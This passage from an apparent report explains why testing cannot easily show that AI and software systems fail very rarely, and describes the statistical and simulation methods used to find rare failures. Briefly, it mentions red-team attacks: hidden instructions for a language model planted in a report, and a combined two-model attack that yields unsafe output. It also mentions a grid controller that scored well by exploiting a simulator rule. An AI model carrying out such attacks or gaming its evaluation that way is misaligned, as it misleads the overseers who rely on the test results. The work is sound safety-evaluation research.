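| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Testers have to choose the length of the test in advance. If they plan 30,000 cases but extend the test to 47,000 when they see one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has about an 8% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Many tests are too short to detect rare failures reliably. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of completing a 500-case test without an error. If staff then use it to process 1,000 targets a day, it will make about one error a day. A perfect score on 500 cases shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which would still allow up to about six errors a day at that rate of use.

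A long test, by contrast, rejects many good systems. If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 cases, a system that fails once in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a failure. Even a system ten times as good as required would fail the test about a quarter of the time. Choosing among several products can also mislead buyers. If ten companies each submit a system with a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes.

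### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

The classic argument, in Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), concerns a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

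Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two ways around this. In the first, developers repair each fault as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to repair 23 faults to meet the aviation requirement, and they would need about 340,000 years to find the last one.

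The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that at least two versions produce. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult, so their programs can fail on the same inputs. Developers would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which again requires an impossibly long test.

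According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that people can justify scientifically "relatively modest". The international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

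A required failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is much easier to test than a rate of 1 in a billion. A computer can run an image classifier on 30,000 pictures in minutes. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can measure moderate failure rates, and that even very strict requirements may be testable for a system that people use rarely but testers can run quickly. In their most favourable example, the system receives one input a month, each test takes a tenth of a second, and all the tests together take 16 days.

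They add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If an expert needs half an hour to judge a proposed plan, 30,000 plans will take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and this knowledge can reduce the number of cases they need. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives a medical example. Radiologists know that an established contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see in scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, its risk could be as high as 1.8%.

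Winkler and colleagues then assume that the new agent probably resembles the old one. Before looking at the 167 patients, they expect the same average risk and give a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. Combining this assumption with the 167 results lowers the upper limit to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the original figure.

The limit depends heavily on the starting assumption. Other assumptions that statisticians commonly treat as neutral can give limits anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. With one convenient family of assumptions, the limit is about 3/(n + b), where n is the number of test cases and b is the weight of the earlier evidence. Evidence worth 20,000 successful cases would therefore reduce a 30,000-case test to 10,000 cases, but the system's developers would have to justify that weight. Maven's results in Afghanistan, for example, would have been a poor reason to shorten a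 test of models meant for the Philippines.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against treating the upper limit on a false-alarm rate as the best estimate. A screening test for newborns had given about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive, for the daughter of one of the three researchers. If the false-alarm rate was as high as the rule of three allowed, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. The best estimate of that chance, which also used expert knowledge of the test, was about 5%. In the same way, commanders who assume the highest false-alarm rate that tests allow will take real alerts about outdated targets too lightly.

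Knowledge of a system's design can help too. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ladkin and Littlewood say that statistics alone are rarely enough and that assessors usually also need to understand the software's internal structure.

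Engineers can read the rules of simple software, such as a program that rejects any generator setting above a fixed limit, so they need fewer trials to check it. Inspection helps less with a large neural network, because its developers cannot work out from its millions of internal numbers how it will treat an unfamiliar input. Mathematical proofs about parts of a system and simulations that search for dangerous cases can also reduce the number of ordinary trials.

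### When the 3/n limit does not apply

Daniels and Tudor (2022) rejected the whole approach, calling it flawed to treat runs of a program as independent trials. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples break the conditions the method requires. If Ladkin is right, the method is sound, but testers have to show that their system meets those conditions.

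According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the conditions require the inputs in the test to have the same distribution as the inputs in use, and a "similar" distribution is not good enough. The result of one trial must not affect another, the probability of failure must stay constant, and testers must notice every failure.

A test can easily leave out the dangerous inputs. Suppose testers run an image classifier on 30,000 summer scenes without a failure, but 1% of the scenes in actual use contain snow, and the classifier fails on one in ten of those. Its real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 the testers calculated. Testing more summer scenes would lower the calculated limit without changing the real failure rate, so the gap between them would grow.

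Ladkin and Littlewood describe a real case in which developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. The developers could have run any number of successful tests with GPS available without discovering this dependence.

Even a representative test shows little about how a system handles each rare condition. If a condition occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a random sample of 30,000 cases contains about 30 examples of it. Even if the system handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate under that condition could still be almost 10%. A system can therefore fail in at most 1 in 10,000 cases overall and still perform poorly in the few situations that matter most.

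Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 30,000 test images are video frames from 100 drone flights. Frames from the same flight show much the same ground, light and vehicles. If the classifier gets either all of a flight's frames right or all of them wrong, the testers have only 100 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 3% instead of 0.01%. The true limit is probably between these two figures, but counting each frame as a separate trial makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

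Updating a model raises a different problem, because the test results describe the old version. If staff can judge 1,000 cases a day, a 30,000-case test takes a month. A company that updates its model every month would replace each version just as its test ended. Fixing a fault found in the test also creates a new version. The developers can rerun the old cases, but they already know them, so a perfect score is weak evidence that the fix introduced no new faults.

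### When nobody knows the right answer

To notice a failure, testers need a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether a system's output is correct. For a photograph of a tank, the oracle can be a record of which vehicle was photographed. No such record exists for a battle plan. The outcome doesn't settle whether the plan was good, because luck can make a good plan fail or a bad one succeed, and nobody can fight the same battle twice to compare plans. Whether a strike was justified depends partly on what the commander could have known and how they weighed the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. Experienced military lawyers may disagree about both.

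Reviewers' mistakes make rare failures harder to measure. If reviewers recognise only half of all failures, testers need 60,000 cases without a reported failure instead of 30,000. If reviewers also wrongly reject 1 in 1,000 good plans, a 30,000-case test will produce about 30 false failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases would produce only about three real failures in that test, so the false ones would obscure them.

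A test that checks only the final answer can also miss a mistake made on the way to it. An agent might propose a reasonable convoy route after reading the wrong unit's fuel report. That plan could work this time, but the same mistake could ruin the next one. Finding such errors takes longer because reviewers have to examine the whole sequence of searches, calculations and actions.

Some researchers use another language model as the judge, but Richard and colleagues cite several reasons for caution. In the first benchmark to compare such judges with experts' assessments of agents, no judge did well on every kind of task. Rewording the scoring instructions without changing their meaning could change the verdict. In another study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that these judges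 are better suited to exploring results and deciding what to examine first than to certifying a system.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues also asked why established test methods work poorly for agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them. The table describes each assumption and how an agent can weaken it.

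| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can divide possible behaviour into classes and test a sample from each. | It invents new sequences of actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects. |
| Known inputs | They can specify the inputs before the test. | It decides which sources to search and retrieves material that nobody chose in advance. |
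| Fixed connections | The system will use the same databases, tools and platforms after approval. | It may gain new tools or call on new helper agents. |
| Repeatability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process. | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow. |
| Current evidence | Test results remain valid until someone declares a change to the system. | Its memory can change its behaviour without any declared change. |
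| Stable objective | The goal in use is the goal in the test. | It changes its priorities, and testers may be unable to tell sensible adaptation from a misunderstood order. |
| Predictable combinations | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole. | Agents pass work to each other, and plans that are valid separately may conflict. |
| Effective supervision | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene. | It acts quickly and changes over time, so a person has less chance to notice a problem and stop it. |

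One of their illustrative scenarios shows how the assumption of bounded behaviour can fail. An agent that allocates forces proposes two moves. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main attacking force an hour before the attack, when that force is most vulnerable. A tester who classes both moves as "reassign a unit" may check the harmless one and assume that the dangerous one is safe too. If 1 reassignment in 500 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 will contain no dangerous ones about 67% of the time.

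The tester could solve the problem in the example by creating a separate class for moves that expose an attacking force, but only because someone has already thought of that danger. Agents can combine units, times and places in too many ways for testers to list every dangerous combination.

Developers could restore some of the assumptions by freezing the model, fixing the list of tools and clearing the agent's memory after each task. Ladkin and Littlewood's method allows testers to treat a long sequence of inputs as one trial if the software then returns to a known starting state. For an agent that maintains a map of ships, one trial could be an eight-hour watch. But 30,000 watches would take 240,000 hours, or about 27 years. A hundred simulated copies could finish in 100 days, but the simulation would have to be realistic and someone would have to be able to judge the results. The agent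 would also lose the memory of earlier watches that makes it useful.

Richard and colleagues propose a framework but do not measure failure rates. They reviewed only public documents, so secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The paper is therefore good evidence of gaps in published methods, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is unsafe. They suggest making narrower claims about what an agent can do and continuing to collect evidence after it enters service.

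### Secrecy, adapting enemies and blackouts that nobody can stage

Passing a military readiness review does not solve these problems. The Pentagon rates the maturity of new technology from level 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to level 9, where the system has worked successfully in real operations. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) write that an AI system could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They say testers may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases to build statistical confidence in AI. By the rule of three, 3,000 sorties without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but only in conditions like those simulated.

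Secrecy makes it harder to collect enough cases. Suppose ten military commands each test the same version of a system on 3,000 different cases and see no failures. Each can claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If the cases represented actual use, the commands could pool their results and claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, but security rules may prevent them from sharing. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how testers chose the cases. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned the conditions in which a detector fails would know how to hide from it.

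An enemy who adapts also breaks the requirement that test inputs match those in use. Testers can include every known form of camouflage and still learn little about a disguise the enemy invents a week later. They can hire people to attack the system, but these attackers may lack a real opponent's time, equipment or local knowledge.

Infrastructure operators cannot black out a city to see how a controller responds. They can disconnect one power line on a mild day, when the others have enough spare capacity, but disconnecting several during a winter storm would endanger customers.

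Natural emergencies are too rare to provide enough trials. A controller that handles ten severe storms in a row could still fail in up to 26% of such storms. In a region with one severe storm a year, those ten trials would take a decade, during which the grid, its customers and probably the controller itself would change. Operators can simulate thousands of storms instead, but the results then depend on the simulator's rules. The competition controller that kept lines disconnected to prevent simulated attacks did well partly because of a rule that doesn't apply to real storms.

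## Searching for rare failures by simulation and proof

Simulation lets testers try out storms and battles that they cannot stage in reality. But if a controller fails in one simulated storm in 10,000, almost every run of an ordinary test ends without a failure and tells testers little about how the controller fails. Testers can learn more from each run by using one of several methods that steer the simulation towards dangerous conditions. Formal verification replaces individual runs with a mathematical proof, and extreme-value extrapolation uses a small test to forecast the worst results of a much larger one. All of these methods depend on a good description of the conditions the system will meet.

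### Covering combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors and their possible values. For a vehicle detector, the factors might include weather, ground cover, viewing angle and camouflage. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Pairwise testing picks a much smaller set of tests in which every pair of values, such as snow with netting or snow with a low sun, appears at least once. The result is a list of the tests that failed.

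Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the tests have to cover 45 × 16 = 720 combinations. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 combinations, one for each pair. Covering any one pair takes 16 tests, so the full set needs at least 16, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

Pairwise testing works well if two conditions are enough to cause a failure. But the same ten factors have 7,680 combinations of three values, and each test contains only 120 of them. A set of 30 tests can include at most 3,600, or 47%. For combinations of four values, the share is at most 12%. A detector that fails only on netted vehicles in snow under a low sun could pass every test, because each pair of these conditions may appear in a different test.

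*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes a power grid controller that has passed tests of equipment failures in many kinds of weather. It might still fail when a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds reduce solar output. Similarly, no scenario in ERCOT's assessment before the 2021 freeze combined extreme demand, plant outages and low wind. Testers can cover every combination of three values, but this takes at least 64 tests.

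A perfect score can't be used to estimate the probability of failure, because testers choose the cases for coverage rather than for how often they occur. The method also requires someone to list the factors, and an agent that picks its own sources and tools can add factors nobody listed.

### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling does give a probability. Testers supply a simulator, a realistic probability f(x) for each set of conditions x, and a second distribution q(x) that picks dangerous conditions more often. They run n cases drawn from q and calculate

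p̂ = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if case i fails and 0 if it does not. The weight f/q corrects for picking some cases too often.

Suppose severe storms make up 1 in 10,000 hours. A random sample of 1,000 hours would probably contain none, so testers draw a storm half the time. Each storm has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If a grid controller fails in 100 of the 500 storms and in none of the other hours, the estimate is

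100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

or one failure in 50,000 hours.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the testers concentrate on the wrong conditions. Suppose the controller also fails on windless evenings, which make up 1 in 1,000 hours, but the testers draw one only once in 100,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that a test of 1,000 runs will include no windless evenings, and its estimate will then miss a failure 50 times as common as the one the testers found. In the other 1% of cases, a single windless evening has a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, which is 100 times too high. The average over many repetitions would be correct, but a team that repeats the test three or four times will usually get similar answers that are all far too low.

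Choosing a good distribution is especially hard for language models, because nobody knows beforehand which texts will cause trouble. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering the model towards harmful answers, sampling from the steered version and using weights to estimate how often the original would give them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found that importance sampling over input texts often failed to find any text that triggered the rarest outputs, and so returned an estimate of zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

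### Approaching a failure in stages

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck published in 2001, searches for failures without requiring testers to guess which conditions cause them. Testers supply a simulator, realistic probabilities for the conditions, and a score for how close each run comes to failure. The method returns a failure probability and a collection of failing cases.

For a power grid, the score could be the load on the busiest line as a share of its capacity. Testers run 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 with the highest loads, which might all be above 80%. They then make small random changes to these cases, rejecting any change that takes the load back below 80%. A further rule keeps the new cases in realistic proportions. When they have 1,000 cases above 80%, they again keep the highest 100, and they continue until the cases reach an overload. If the next thresholds are 90%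 and 96%, the probability of an overload is

P(above 80%) × P(above 90%, given above 80%) × P(above 96%, given above 90%) × P(above 100%, given above 96%) = 0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

The first stage takes 1,000 runs. Each later stage takes 900, because the 100 cases kept from the previous stage count towards its 1,000. The total is 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs.

The relative error of a probability p estimated from N independent runs is √((1 − p)/(pN)). For a stage with p = 0.1 and N = 1,000, this is 9.5%. Over four such stages, the errors combine to √4 × 9.5%, or 19%. Plain sampling would need about 280,000 runs to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 with the same relative error. However, the cases within a stage are not independent, because most are altered copies of the 100 that the testers kept. The true error is therefore larger than 19%, and the staged method saves fewer runs than calculated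 here.

Subset simulation also needs a score that rises as failure approaches, as the load on a power line usually does. An outdated target record provides no such score, because the software's output looks equally normal whether the building is a barracks or a school. The flight plan that stopped the UK's air traffic system also had no obvious near misses. Without a rising score to guide it, subset simulation may do no better than random sampling at finding failures like these.

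In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to language models. Their software turns random numbers into prompts, and they score each answer for length or repetition. They tested ten models with publicly available weights on both measures, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. They report estimating the probability of extreme answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the results varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in actual use. A commander would care more about dangerous advice, which is much harder to score than length because the score would have to rise steadily as the advice became more dangerous.

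Parulekar and Liu applied a related method, multilevel splitting, to the internal activity of small language models instead of their input text. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting beat the strongest existing method on two of three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the existing method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. That bias would suit a safety audit, but it could also lead testers to spend time on problems that hardly ever occur.

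### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

Many accidents develop through a sequence of events, such as a turn, a slow response and a second turn. Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to look for the most likely sequence that ends in failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision with another aircraft. In September 2018 the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for an older system, TCAS.

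The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm receives a reward for each simulated encounter:

reward = bonus for a near collision − closest distance if there is none + Σ ln(probability of each step).

The distance term guides the search towards closer encounters. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if two sequences both end in a near collision, the more likely one gets the higher reward. Without the probability term, the search could return mostly absurd cases, such as Lee and colleagues' example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

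The algorithm repeatedly simulates sequences and uses more of its runs to extend the promising ones. It requires no information about how the collision-avoidance software works. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the aircraft simulator is too complicated to control directly, so the algorithm chooses the starting values of the simulator's random-number generators instead.

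The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. The simulated aircraft began on courses likely to bring them together, and the algorithm then searched for ways to make them fail, so these figures are not accident rates. In a separate study of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 1 in 5,700.

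The individual cases were more useful than the totals. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to an instruction to climb. The pilot then climbed, although the aircraft was now below the other one. In some encounters between three aircraft, all three received conflicting messages and held the same climb rate, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, which suggests that the method can find real faults.

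Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which only one of the two systems failed. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed. A second search of the same size found 22 in which only TCAS failed. Ordinary simulations also favoured ACAS X. This kind of comparison would suit an AI model that changes every month, because the search directly targets cases that the new version handles worse than the old one.

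A search that finds nothing does not show that the system is safe, since the algorithm may have missed a failure. A search also cannot find failures that the simulator excludes. The sensors in this simulator had no noise, and every pilot obeyed instructions perfectly after a fixed delay. The method would work the same way on a neural network, although ACAS X was not one. For a grid controller, the distance term could be the spare capacity on the busiest line.

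### Proving a limit for every input

A test checks one input at a time. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The user supplies the neural network, the range of inputs and the property. The software returns a proof, an input that violates the property, or "unknown" if it runs out of time or cannot calculate precisely enough.

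One approach follows the whole range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. Suppose the network subtracts one internal number from another, and the two are always equal but can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.0. The difference is always zero, but a crude calculation that tracks the two ranges separately would allow anything from −0.4 to +0.4. More precise software keeps track of how the numbers are related and divides the range into smaller pieces, which gives tighter limits but takes longer. *E-Globe* (2026) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed for an exact answer can grow very quickly with the size of the network.

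Giraud and colleagues used verification on their neural networks for optimal power flow. They also trained a second set of networks with a penalty for the worst violation that the verification software could not rule out. The table shows how far schedules from the design that predicts voltages could exceed a generator's power limit, assuming 100 MW per unit.

| Grid | Worst case in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Proven limit, with penalty | Proven limit, without penalty |
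|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 30 MW | 73 MW | 6,889 MW |
| 118 buses | 148 MW | 232 MW | 7,098 MW |
| 300 buses | 370 MW | 1,720 MW | 17,185 MW |
| 793 buses | 76 MW | 466 MW | 382,000 MW |

For the 793-bus grid, the proof guarantees that no pattern of demand within the stated range can make the specially trained network exceed any generator's limit by more than 466 MW. Tests had already found a violation of 76 MW, so the true worst case is between 76 and 466 MW. For the network trained without the penalty, the proven bound of 382,000 MW is correct but useless, because it is about 29 times the grid's nominal demand. The software had only a few minutes for each calculation, and more time might have tightened some of the bounds.

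With the penalty, the largest network took 28 hours to train instead of 20. The software proved that the network for the smallest grid would never overload a line within the range, but it could not prove this for the larger grids. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining voltage violations may still be too large for widespread use.

These networks have three hidden layers of 75 to 250 artificial neurons each and fewer than a million connections, whereas large language models have many billions. It would also be difficult to state the property to prove, because "never recommends an unlawful strike" has no agreed mathematical form.

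The guarantee covers only the range of demand used in training, 60% to 100% of nominal, and a grid with its usual lines in service. It also does not cover properties the engineers did not check. On the 793-bus grid, the specially trained network matched total demand to within about 1.3%, but at individual points it matched only about 85% of demand on average. A schedule could therefore stay within a proven limit and still give some customers the wrong amount of power.

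Dalrymple argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids. He leads Safeguarded AI, a programme of almost £60 million at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme aims to have advanced AI produce narrow control systems together with proofs that they stay within safe limits. A separate program would check each proof, and operators would monitor whether actual conditions still matched the mathematical model. In June 2025 the researchers were still developing the mathematical languages for this.

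Dalrymple's strongest argument for proof is that it can show when repairing one failure would cause another. If a controller wrongly shuts down a power station when demand is high, engineers might add a rule against such shutdowns, and that rule could later block a necessary emergency shutdown. A proof that covers both situations would expose the conflict. But someone still has to estimate the probability that the grid will leave the conditions the proof assumes. The nuclear industry, his own example of a safe one, also accepts systems that are only probably safe, often requiring a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 a year.

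### Forecasting rare outputs from a small test

No proof of this kind covers a large language model, and a developer cannot test as many questions as users will ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk across a large number of queries from a much smaller sample. For each query in the sample, they measured the probability that the model's answer would show an unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a single answer, because a query can have a small chance of a bad answer even if the first few answers are harmless.

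They converted each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, suggests that the share S of queries above a high score often follows a simple pattern:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fitted the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample. The worst of n queries corresponds roughly to S = 1/n, so the forecast is

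ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In this formula, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a bad answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, the factor is 3/4. The formula then predicts about 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

To test this, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two versions of Claude and their base models, they used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

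The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of more than 3,000. Most of the tests measured the probability of one prewritten harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

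The total risk can be high even if the worst query is unlikely to produce a bad answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also calculate this total risk, which may matter more to an army whose staff ask thousands of routine questions a day.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An enemy who plants instructions in documents would break this assumption, and the first week of a war might too. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. Their experiments used requests for dangerous information and multiple-choice questions about an AI system's conduct, so their accuracy figures may not apply to advice about targets or power lines.

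### How the methods compare

| Method | What it finds | Does it give a probability? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | Failures caused by a few listed conditions together | No | Dozens of tests for pairs, many more for larger combinations |
| Importance sampling | Failures in places where testers expect danger | Yes, but it can be far too low if they look in the wrong place | Often thousands of runs, plus a good sampling distribution |
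| Subset simulation | Failures that a score approaches gradually | Yes | About 3,700 runs for 1 in 10,000 in the example |
| Adaptive stress testing | Likely sequences of events that end in failure | It ranks sequences but gives no overall failure rate | A long search from each starting point |
| Formal verification | A proof, or an input that breaks the stated property | No, the result covers every input in the range | Computing time that grows quickly with network size |
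| Extreme-value extrapolation | A forecast of the worst result in a larger set of queries | Yes, if the queries stay similar | Hundreds of queries, sometimes with many answers to each |

These methods work best together. A team could start with pairwise tests to catch simple faults, use adaptive stress testing to find dangerous sequences, and then use importance sampling centered on those sequences to estimate how often they occur. Formal verification could cover the small part of the system that enforces hard limits.

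### Failures that the simulator leaves out

A search in simulation can find failures that the simulator's builders did not imagine, because they have to model the components of a failure but don't have to foresee every combination. For example, a programmer can give a simulator pilots, response delays and altitude changes without foreseeing that two aircraft will cross during a delay, and the search can then find that sequence. The main objection to this method, that a simulator contains only the failures its builders imagined, is therefore too strong.

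A simulator cannot reveal failures whose causes it leaves out. If every simulated sensor is perfect, no number of runs will reveal a failure caused by sensor noise. Invented rules can hide failures too. In the 2026 grid competition, a controller avoided most simulated attacks by exploiting a rule that real storms don't follow. Simulators can also make failures look more likely than they are. Pilots in the ACAS X simulator received no early warnings about nearby traffic, so some of the sudden manoeuvres that led to near collisions were even less likely in reality than the simulator suggested.

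An error in the assumed probabilities can be much larger than the sampling error. Suppose each of two power lines has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a storm. If the simulator treats the failures as independent, both lines fail in 1 storm in 10,000. If wind that brings down one line has a 50% chance of bringing down the other, both fail in 1 storm in 200, which is 50 times as often. A subset simulation that assumes independence could estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure to within about 19% and still understate the true probability by a factor of about 50.

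Engineers can check a digital twin, a software model kept up to date with data from the real system, by feeding it past conditions and comparing its output with measurements. For a power grid, they could replay last year's demand and weather and compare the predicted flow on each line with the recorded one. But a match on hundreds of mild days is weak evidence that the twin will be accurate in a freeze. A twin of the Texas grid that relied on the generating units' stated minimum design temperatures would have predicted that most of the units that failed in the 2021 freeze would keep running. Replaying an earlier freeze might have exposed the mistake, if engineers had not already used that freeze to adjust the twin.

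Building a simulator that decision-makers trust can take a long time, as it did for the American F-35 fighter. According to Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, in *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, the programme needed its Joint Simulation Environment to test combat situations that were too dangerous or expensive to fly. The developers underestimated how hard it would be to match real-world data, and had to abandon their first design and start again. The second version succeeded and helped the aircraft enter full-rate production. But it became operational only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, so the faults it revealed cost more to fix.

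Schmidt and colleagues warn that even a slightly inaccurate digital twin can give dangerously misleading results. They want the Pentagon to test its testing tools as rigorously as it tests weapons. Thousands of virtual trials could show how a drone's software behaves in many situations, but they say the automation needed for realistic trials is still immature. A simulation of how an enemy commander will react to a strike is even harder to check, because there are no flight recordings to compare it with, as there are for a drone.

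Researchers can check parts of a wargame against reality, such as how fast vehicles move, how much fuel they use and how often a weapon hits. They can also replay a historical battle, but if the simulated army usually loses and the real one won, the real army may have been lucky. Replaying many battles would give a better answer, but older battles are weak evidence of how commanders will use AI, and an enemy who knows about the software may behave in ways not seen in any past battle.

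## Field trials, parallel running and monitoring in service

In a field trial, testers replace some of a simulator's assumptions with real operators or real data. They may discover problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a confusing screen, a late data feed or an out-of-date database. But a trial runs at the pace of ordinary work, so it usually covers far fewer cases than a simulation, and most rare events will not happen during the trial.

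### Exercises with an opposing team

In an opposing-team exercise, some participants play the enemy against a staff that uses the AI system. This is a good way to find failures that depend on an opponent who adapts. The opposing team might copy whatever camouflage works, or plant a report containing hidden instructions for a language model. A grid operator can hold a similar exercise with a team that falsifies sensor readings.

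The results depend on what the organisers reward. If they tell the team to win the battle, it may ignore the software, because an ordinary ambush works well enough. If they reward the team for each wrong recommendation the staff accept, the team will look for the software's weaknesses.

The team should attack the whole system as well as its parts. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve military planning, but it shows that testing two components separately can miss a danger that arises when they are combined.

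Exercises are a poor way to find failures that no opponent provokes, such as a false record about a building that neither side has reason to visit. They also give little idea of how often a failure would occur in war, because the opposing team causes failures on purpose.

### Air Force trials of planning software

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second experiment, developers watched battle-management crews match weapons to targets and built tools to help them. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In the third, American, British and Canadian operators used tools that drafted longer plans that also had to account for fuel, timing and risk.

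| Experiment | Speed | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, June 2025 | About seven times as fast with AI | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH 2, 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | On par with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

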